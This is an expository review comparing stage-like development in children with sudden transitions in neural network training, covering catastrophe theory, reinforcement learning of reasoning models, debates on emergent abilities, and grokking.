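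Broad skills may have a more stable order than individual prompts because they are measured over many examples. BLiMP tests each point of grammar with 1,000 sentence pairs, so random differences in when a model learns each pair largely average out. Two prompts for the same skill may have almost equal expected learning times, in which case the order in which the model learns them is a matter of chance.

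### What psychologists mean by a stage

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children's thinking develops in stages. In this tradition, a stage has to meet stricter conditions than a period between two rapid changes:

- The child must reason in a qualitatively different way, rather than just faster or more accurately.
- Children must go through the stages in the same order, although their ages may differ.
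- The new way of reasoning should appear across related tasks at about the same time.

The last condition, coherence, is a problem even for Piaget's own examples. Children learn that rearranging objects doesn't change their number well before they learn that reshaping an object doesn't change its volume, although the two seem to require similar reasoning.

Networks meet some of these conditions better than others. The transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains changed qualitatively when they moved from counting single states to counting pairs. The grammar results are evidence that different runs learn in a similar order. Coherence is weaker, since Choshen and colleagues found that points of grammar about word forms improved together but those about syntax had no typical learning curve. When they grouped the curves by shape, many groups mixed different kinds of grammar.

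### The balance scale

Psychologists have often tested for stages of development with a balance scale. A child sees weights at different distances from the pivot and predicts which side will go down. Robert Siegler described four rules that children use. Suppose five equal weights sit at distance 1 on the left and two sit at distance 3 on the right.

| Rule | How the child decides | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
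| 1 | Compares the weights only | Left |
| 2 | Compares the weights, and the distances only if the weights are equal | Left |
| 3 | Considers both, and guesses if they conflict | A guess |
| 4 | Multiplies weight by distance | Right, because 6 is more than 5 |

One answer isn't enough to identify which rule a child is using. A child who adds weight and distance would get 6 on the left and 5 on the right, and so give the same wrong answer as a child using Rule 1. Siegler therefore used several types of problem and looked at the pattern of answers.

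Children can score lower after advancing from one rule to the next. If the five weights are moved out to distance 2, the left side goes down, because weight times distance is 10 on the left and 6 on the right. Children who use Rule 1 or 2 get this right, but those who have advanced to Rule 3 have to guess.

In 1989, the psychologist James McClelland trained a small neural network on balance-scale problems. He included extra problems with equal distances because he assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance. The network's answers fitted Rule 1, then Rule 2, then Rule 3, but it didn't reliably reach Rule 4. The network had no explicit rules, so a sequence of rule-like answers doesn't show that a learner is following rules. The order depended partly on McClelland's choice of training problems.

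### Testing for a genuine jump

Van Der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, proposed stricter tests based on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems whose behaviour can jump when conditions change smoothly. In their model, called the cusp, the stable values of a behaviour X are solutions of

X³ − aX − b = 0

where a and b are the conditions. If a = 3, there are three solutions whenever b is between −2 and 2, but the middle one is unstable. As b slowly increases, X follows the lowest solution until b = 2, where X jumps from −1 to 2. If b then decreases, X doesn't jump back until b = −2. If a is negative, there is only one solution, and X changes smoothly.

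*Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1995) applied the model to another of Piaget's tasks. An experimenter pours liquid from one of two identical glasses into a glass of a different shape, and the child judges whether the amount is still the same. Very young children tend to guess. Children of about four to six score below chance because they consistently choose the glass with the higher level. Older children understand that the amount hasn't changed.

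In this version of the model, the two conditions are how misleading the glasses look and the child's cognitive capacity. When both are high, the child may consistently give either the wrong answer or the right one, and a small change can cause a jump between them. When only one is high, only one answer is stable.

The model predicts several signs, called catastrophe flags. Scores should form two clusters, answers should become more variable near the transition, and the change should be sudden. The jump should also show hysteresis, as X does in the example with a = 3. Hartelman and Molenaar point out that researchers can look for these flags while knowing very little about the underlying process. Van der Maas and Molenaar used a computerised version of the task to test children for sudden jumps, unusual variability and hysteresis, and concluded that the results generally supported Piaget's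 account of this transition.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar repeated McClelland's experiments in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996). They applied tests of this kind to the network and found no evidence of stage transitions. The network had reproduced much of the order in which children acquire rules, but without the discontinuity that catastrophe theory requires.

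Raijmakers and colleagues also studied how learners adapt when the rewarded choice changes. A learner who has been rewarded for choosing black over white might next be rewarded for choosing white, or for choosing a particular shape. Someone who has learned that colour matters should adapt more easily to the first change. Raijmakers and colleagues found that their networks behaved more like learners of links between stimuli and responses than learners of such a rule. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) repeat a related objection, that networks may learn associations tied to their training examples rather than concepts.

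The negative result applies to particular small networks, and later networks have met some of the criteria. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found are one of the flags, although the clusters appeared when model size or data changed, rather than during a single run. Two clusters don't establish a cusp, because a random choice between two solutions early in training could also produce them. Researchers could test for hysteresis by slowly raising the share of exam questions in the training data, then lowering it, and checking whether the skill appears and disappears at different shares.

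### Overlapping strategies and U-shaped curves

Siegler later moved away from the idea that children replace one rule with the next. In his overlapping-waves theory, children have several strategies at once and gradually change how often they use each one. When adding 3 and 5, for example, a child may count from one, count on from five or remember the answer, and may use a different method the next time. Average performance over many problems can therefore rise smoothly even though each answer comes from a distinct strategy.

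Park and colleagues fitted a mixture of four algorithms to transformers. The mixture resembles Siegler's theory because the algorithms overlapped and their shares changed during training. This is a closer resemblance than learning skills in the same order, because it concerns how the learner produces its answers. But the mixture describes a network's predicted probabilities, whereas Siegler's theory describes a child choosing a method for each problem.

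Overlapping strategies can also explain why performance sometimes gets worse before it gets better. Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, later sometimes say "goed", and finally return to "went". The usual explanation is that they first memorise common verbs and then apply the regular "-ed" ending too widely. A large study by Gary Marcus and colleagues in 1992 found that the median rate of such errors was about 2.5% of irregular past-tense forms. The dip is therefore much shallower than the term "U-shaped" may suggest.

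In 1986, David Rumelhart and McClelland reproduced the U-shape in a neural network without programming in a rule. But they had trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, before adding 410 others all at once, most of them regular. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that this change in the data had caused the dip, and that children's experience doesn't change this way.

Language models can produce a similar dip without such a change. Evanson and colleagues found that accuracy on sentences requiring a singular verb first fell and then rose, while accuracy on plural verbs did the reverse. The models preferred plural verbs early in training, and later overcame this preference in simple sentences but not in more complex ones. Both curves fit a general preference that the model later learns to limit. Showing that children and models share a mechanism would require more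 evidence, such as the same kinds of verb causing errors in both.

### Children and language models

Evanson and colleagues also compared their 48 models with data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and six years old. The children learned simple sentences before questions, and questions before relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". In 46 of the 48 models, subject–verb agreement developed in the same order across these three sentence types.

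This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Three skills can be learned in only six orders, so a single order would match the children's by chance one time in six. The 46 matching runs show that the models' order is reliable, but they aren't independent matches with children, because the models shared an architecture and training text.

The order also depends on when a skill counts as learned. In this comparison, Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed 55%. When they instead used the time to reach 90% of final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills to develop. They suggest that skills with low final accuracy can reach 90% of that accuracy early by chance.

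The models and children differed in how they learned, too. Evanson and colleagues divided the tests into three groups, from early to late. The models began to improve on all three within the first few hundred steps, so they started learning the later skills before they had mastered the earlier ones. They also appeared to use a shortcut in relative clauses, since they did well only when a nearby noun had the same number as the subject. The models therefore resembled children only in the order of learning. Even that order could have different causes, since simple sentences are both more common and less complex than relative clauses.

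One theory of how children learn categories suggests that they and neural networks may learn through a similar mechanism. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied linear networks trained to predict an item's properties, such as "can fly", from its name, such as "canary". The networks learned to distinguish plants from animals before birds from fish, because the broader distinction accounts for more of the differences in properties and so has a larger singular value. Young children also tend to learn broad distinctions before narrow ones.

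The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. If most animals in the data have bones, learning what animals have in common makes the network more likely to attribute bones to a worm, a mistake children sometimes make too. The network corrects this when it later learns the component that separates worms from other animals.

The same equations therefore account for the order of learning, the rapid transitions and a particular kind of error, which is more than the grammar comparison explains. But many learners that pick up strong patterns before weak ones would behave similarly, so these similarities don't show that children's brains use anything like gradient descent. A more demanding test would be to teach children and networks the same invented categories, vary how many properties separate the categories, and compare how long each distinction takes to learn and which mistakes children and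 networks make along the way.

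## Sudden shifts in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model learns from its own attempts at problems, such as maths questions or programming tasks, instead of from existing text. A program checks each final answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with no credit for good intermediate steps. A model that almost never solves a problem therefore has very little to learn from, which can cause a long plateau even without a saddle point.

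### How a rare success becomes common

Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and attempt i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure's is −0.26. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on such problems even with large batches or longer runs.

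A model with only two outcomes, success and failure, shows how slow the start can be. Let a single parameter θ set the probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is p, and its slope is p(1 − p), so plain policy gradient changes θ at the rate p(1 − p). Since a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much,

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p appears because the model learns from successes, which are rare. The other appears because θ has little effect on p while p is small. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)), which gives

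dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The table compares the two with supervised training, which gives the model the correct answer every time. It also includes a version of GRPO that estimates the standard deviation from groups of 16.

| Training method | Time from p = 0.001 to one half | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1,013 | 27 |
| Divided by the exact standard deviation | 63 | 11 |
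| Divided by the standard deviation in groups of 16 | about 270 | 12 |
| Supervised training on the correct answer | 8 | 13 |

Groups of 16 do worse than the exact formula because, at a success probability of p = 0.001, a group contains any successes only 1.6% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that training can use only the fraction of attempts that succeeded, not p itself.

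Starting from p = 0.0001 makes the wait with plain policy gradient about ten times as long, much like the wait with three small factors. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the wait by giving more weight to very hard and very easy questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this extra weight as a bias and removes it. In the two-outcome model, this correction would lengthen the plateau on hard problems.

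### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim of a sudden change in RLVR comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In one solution from the middle of training, the model broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

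DeepSeek used the term "aha moment" for a sudden increase in how often its model used the word "wait". The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. By contrast, the combined count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level.

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and answer length at that step to the change. Longer answers have more room for the word "wait", so the change may also have caused some of the later spikes in its use.

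Liu and colleagues then tested whether the behaviour was new. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before reinforcement learning, 500 maths questions and found a fair number of self-reflections, including "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" to pretraining and to mid-training, a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It notes that a report of self-verification emerging in a trillion-parameter model didn't measure how often the base model already used "wait".

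"Aha" phrases are also a poor indicator of self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which a model learned complex self-correction without adopting the "aha" tone. The "aha moment" is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning made an existing style more common, but weak evidence that the model suddenly learned to check its work.

### Style, length and problems solved

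A model's formatting can change long before its reasoning does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that about 86% of the total strengthening of internal features occurred in the first 50 training steps, when the model was mostly learning the required format. Reasoning improved more slowly, and after an apparent plateau, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient scoring from 30.0% to 40.8%.

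Even a large rise in accuracy may only restore an ability that the prompt had suppressed. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 33.1% when given only the question and 7.9% with the prompt template used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions raised the average to around 40% in either case. On a training curve that starts with the template, most of the gain would look like new ability.

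The usual GRPO objective favours long wrong answers because it divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does. When Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, answers still grew longer as the reward rose, but they stopped growing after progress slowed. Some of the lengthening may therefore reflect better reasoning, but length alone isn't enough to tell how much.

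*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models from several families first became more reliable at routine steps such as calculation. Their high-level plans then became more varied, while accuracy and answer length rose.

### Plateaus on problems the model can't yet solve

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for jumps on problems that their starting model appeared unable to solve. They adapted a puzzle game, Manufactoria, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a new language that could not have been in its training data. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory had to accept every tape containing a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these puzzles in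 128 attempts.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with less than 1% of programs passing every test. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

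The shared method helps explain why the whole family improved together. Each step included 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. At a success rate of 0.1%, a step has a 54% chance of containing at least one success, and learning from that success can help with the other puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call the pattern grokking, but unlike in ordinary grokking, the success rate stayed low during the plateau even on the training puzzles.

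The HAS jump also occurred in Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family. In another task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of the problems, so it needed no partial credit. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. On REGEX, a family of Manufactoria puzzles, performance jumped and later collapsed.

Reusing earlier successful attempts made the HAS jump happen earlier, though the model then converged more slowly. Training first on a related family helped only if the two families had a similar structure. REGEX, which also involves matching patterns, prepared the model for HAS, but a family of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not. Partial credit was not enough on a harder family called PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution.

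### When easier problems bridge the gap

Most RLVR runs mix easy and hard problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times, so any improvement on a question it almost never solved had to come largely from training on other questions.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a one-layer transformer that has to apply L operations in the right order. The model can already perform each operation, but its attention has to learn which one comes next from a reward given only for the final result. They proved that the model can learn short problems this way, but that beyond a critical length the gradient is exponentially small at the start of training. Supervised training on the intermediate steps can overcome this problem.

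A calculation shows how a mixture of problem lengths helps. Suppose the model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It solves 90% of five-step problems, 67% of 20-step problems and 20% of 80-step problems, but only 0.004% of 500-step problems. If the data contain only five-step and 500-step problems, the model has little left to learn from the short ones and almost never solves the long ones. Problems of 20 and 80 steps still provide a strong training signal, and as the model improves on them, it also solves 500-step problems more often.

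Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the model progresses from easy to hard problems though no one sets the order. The theory predicts smooth progress when each difficulty level is at most a moderate multiple of the one before, and a long plateau followed by a jump when the ratio is very large. This resembles the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues, in which learning one term strengthens the signal for the next.

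Experiments with language models on multiplication agreed with the prediction. Models progressed steadily when the digit counts in the training mixture were closely spaced, while wide gaps led to late jumps or no progress on the longest numbers. The proof assumes that the model has already mastered every individual step, so it can explain only how a model learns to combine skills, not how it acquires a missing one.

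*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also found that models needed more training to reach 90% accuracy on deeper problems. In some of the harder settings, their outputs stayed varied for longer before settling on reliable patterns.

### Problems that flip back and forth

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on individual problems. They counted a jump whenever the model went from no correct attempts at a problem at one checkpoint to at least one at the next. They trained the model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps, then restarted from the step with the most jumps and continued training with different random attempts.

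In one continuation, an average of 120 problems went from no successes to some, but 116 went from some to none. In the other, about 118 gained their first successes and 103 lost all of theirs. Many of these changes may be due to chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in the 64 attempts that Zhu and colleagues used. Between two tests, it would therefore appear to go from no successes to some about a quarter of the time, and from some to none equally often.

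Zhu and colleagues also found that shortly before a model first solved a problem, it tended to be less certain about its next token near the beginning of its failed attempts than in the rest of the answer. They used this pattern to rank failed attempts, so that the model could learn from groups in which every attempt was wrong. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. Each exam has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to about three problems on the first and two on the second.

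### Problems that never improve

The two-outcome model predicts that a language model will eventually improve on any problem it occasionally solves. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems where this didn't happen. They studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time, and called a problem unlearnable if the model made some correct attempts during training but its success rate was still below 10% at the end.

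| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct attempt in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The first two categories include only problems that behaved the same way in all three training runs, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

A shortage of successes could not explain the gap. It remained when Chen and colleagues gave every problem one correct and seven incorrect attempts per update, reusing old successes when necessary. Larger groups, supervised training on correct solutions and looser limits on updates didn't close it either.

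The gradients from correct attempts at unlearnable problems differed greatly from those for other problems, so training on the other problems did not help with these. The correct answers also often followed incoherent or mistaken reasoning. Rewarding a lucky answer may strengthen steps that don't work the next time. The two-outcome model leaves this out because it treats every success as the same action. With much longer training, accuracy on some unlearnable problems did rise sharply, but accuracy on held-out problems fell, perhaps because the trained model had memorised answers.

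### Jumps beneath a smooth average

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, followed individual problems through a slow, fairly smooth stage of RLVR. Much of their evidence comes from a toy model in which reasoning is a random walk through a network of 800 points, and training adjusts the probability of each move. The model learned 128 question-answer pairs at once. Accuracy on several of the pairs it learned late rose in sharp S-shaped curves at different times, while average accuracy improved gradually.

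The variation in path length also peaked during each rise. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of a continuous phase transition, but path length would also vary most partway through any smooth change from failure to success, when failed and successful paths are mixed. A rise that becomes sharper as the network grows would be stronger evidence.

A different effect appeared in a real language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned some problems and later forgot them. In the toy network, such forgetting happened when two questions needed different moves from the same point and training reinforced only one. The same kind of conflict might cause the forgetting in the language model, but the researchers couldn't observe it there directly.

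*Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) found a sharp S-curve in a language model trained on a single base-7 addition problem. Accuracy on 128 new problems peaked near the jump, so continuing to reinforce the one solution eventually made the model generalize less well.

### New strategies or amplified successes

Many improvements in RLVR need no new strategy. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The original model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and its average success rate per attempt was 23.5%. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that RLVR mainly reinforces answers that were already likely. The jump in the bouncing-ball task also fits this explanation, because the model solved some of the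 problems from the start. After training, it could combine skills it had practised separately, but it still almost never solved problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

The HAS puzzles are the strongest evidence that a model learned a new strategy. If the original model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its 12,800 failures imply a success rate below about 0.02%. Ordinary GRPO couldn't amplify successes this rare, but partial credit led the model to programs it had almost never written before.

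But the late jump probably came from amplification. Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO can learn only after at least one program passes every test, so the model must have written complete solutions before its success rate rose sharply. Sun and colleagues say the model discovered the key strategy at the jump, and they could still be right if the early successes were special cases and a general method appeared later. Comparing the few successful programs from the plateau with those written after the jump would help settle this. If the plateau programs used the same method, the model found its strategy during the plateau, while its success rate was still below 1%.

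## Whether sudden change is real or hides gradual progress

Sceptics about sudden learning often argue in three steps:

1. A score jumps as training time or model size increases.
2. A smoother measure of the same models does not jump.
3. Therefore, nothing in the models jumped.

This explains some well-known jumps. But other jumps also appear in smoother measures, and a smooth measure can hide sudden changes inside a model.

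### How scoring creates a jump

The best-known version of the dispute concerns model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric.

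Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than three percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability completely.

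Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. The researchers acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't independent, but the curves had much the same shape as the formula predicts.

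"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps that the researchers created on purpose through their choice of measure. The average error of a small network that reconstructs images fell smoothly as they enlarged it. When they counted only the images with an error below a cut-off, the network seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

Their evidence from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, is less direct. Over 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests used those metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to the cut-off they used to detect emergence automatically. The total change in score had to be over 100 times the typical change between neighbouring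 model sizes, whereas a straight-line rise across six sizes gives a ratio of 5.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported abilities are artefacts of this kind, not that language models can't have emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The jump in exact match can also matter in practice, since a sum with one wrong digit is often useless.

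### Jumps that remain in continuous measures

A smoother measure is relevant only if it measures the same ability. For example, a model's probability for the right option in a multiple-choice test may rise because the model has learned what answers usually look like. If its probabilities for the wrong options rise just as much, it is no better at choosing. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that this happened in an earlier study, where the probabilities of the right and wrong options separated only near the end of training.

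They make a similar objection to the Brier score, one of the continuous measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The score can therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 before the model learns to answer any of the questions.

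Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Performance depended mainly on the training loss, whatever the model's size. On eight benchmarks it improved from the beginning. On the other four, which were the MMLU exam, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and school maths problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. (This value depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.)

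Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exams when they measured the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score was no better than 0.75 before the threshold. Learning the exam format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because performance on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. The exam results are good evidence against a pure scoring artefact. The maths results are weaker evidence, since they scored those problems only by exact match. Performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so Du and colleagues found a delayed start rather than a jump.

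Sharper changes appear in the loss on individual tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared Pythia models of different sizes in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They found some tokens whose loss dropped at one size, but for most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. They had only one run per size, so some of the drops may be noise. Baherwani and colleagues also found sharp rises in token probability within single Pythia runs.

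### Sparse parity and the signal under a flat loss

Even a sudden drop in a continuous loss may follow a long period of steady internal change. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied this with sparse parity, the lone-product task from the staircase experiments. The label is the product of k of the n input entries, and the network has to learn which k matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that picks a set with two of the three entries right still predicts no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

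Many kinds of network stayed near 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly. Barak and colleagues found several signs that the networks weren't searching at random, although this pattern looks like a random search that eventually succeeds. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs did. The time a run took depended mostly on its starting weights, not on the random examples used to train it. Making the network wider soon stopped helping, even though a wider network would let a random search try more sets at once.

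From the first training step, the gradient contains a weak signal about which entries determine the label. For example, one ReLU unit might start with all its weights equal to 1 and be trained to make its output agree with the label. The unit is active when the entries add up to zero or more. The average push on weight i is the average of label × xᵢ over all inputs, counting inputs where the unit is inactive as zero. If entry i is one of the k entries whose product is the label, multiplying by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 entries. Otherwise, multiplying by xᵢ gives a product of k + 1 entries. The unit's activity is more strongly correlated with the shorter product, so the relevant weights get a larger push.

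The Fourier gap measures this difference. Let f be a function of the inputs, here the unit's activity, and let f̂(T) be the average of f times the product of the entries in a set T. If S is the set of relevant entries, f has a Fourier gap of γ at S when

|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ that leaves out one entry of S and every set S⁺ that adds one. With n = 51 and k = 4, the push is about 0.0011 on the relevant weights and 0.00007 on the others. A single example adds noise of about 0.7, so it takes a few hundred thousand examples for the larger push to stand out. With k = 2, the push is 0.056 and a few hundred examples are enough.

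Barak and colleagues found such growth in their trained networks, where the largest change in any weight since the start rose gradually while accuracy stayed flat. They also solved a simpler network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum covers a separate block of entries, only one of which matters. For k = 3 and starting weights of 1, the relevant weight w in each block grows as in the early stage of the three-factor model:

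dw/dt = w², so 1/w = 1 − t

and the irrelevant weights don't change. Suppose each block has 10,001 entries, so that the irrelevant ones add noise of about 100 to each sum. The error then stays above 49% until t = 0.97, by which time w has grown to about 35. It falls to 1% by t = 0.996. During this run the error drops off a cliff, w grows faster and faster, and 1/w falls in a straight line.

### Grokking in modular addition

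In grokking, the hidden progress happens after the network has fitted its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

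From the finished network's weights, the researchers worked out how it adds a and b:

1. It places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
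4. It adds up these scores for five values of k, called the key frequencies.

For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which lies at the same point on the circle as the correct answer, 13. With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. Using five frequencies widens the gap. Deleting any key frequency from the network's output made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

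Nanda and colleagues used these deletions to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit for addition improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed from the output, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
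|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit therefore formed well before the test loss dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the circuit's answers. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, then removes the memorised solution because the circuit can do the same job with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

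*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. If so, the transition began thousands of epochs before the test score improved. But the change inside the network wasn't entirely gradual. During cleanup, the total size of the weights fell more sharply than before, and the weights quickly concentrated on a few frequencies.

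### When many jumps make a smooth curve

A smooth average loss can hide a sudden change in one skill. Michaud and colleagues propose that it hides a great many, because a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If quantum k helps to predict a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount, the average loss after n quanta is about

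L = a + C n^(−α)

where a is the loss that remains when the model has learned everything and C is a constant.

For example, suppose α = 1 and each quantum lowers the loss on its own tokens by 1 nat. Quantum k then affects a fraction 0.608/k² of tokens. The remaining reducible loss, averaged over all tokens, is 0.058 nats after 10 quanta and 0.0060 after 100. Learning the 101st quantum lowers the average loss by only 0.00006 nats, or 1% of what is left, although the loss on the tokens that need it drops by a full nat.

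Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 sparse parity tasks, each using three of 100 bits, with some tasks much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. The rarest tasks took longest to learn, though the difference was smaller than the theory predicted.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens whose loss falls at several model sizes depend on several quanta, but a gradual process would look the same. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients to try to recover the quanta. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

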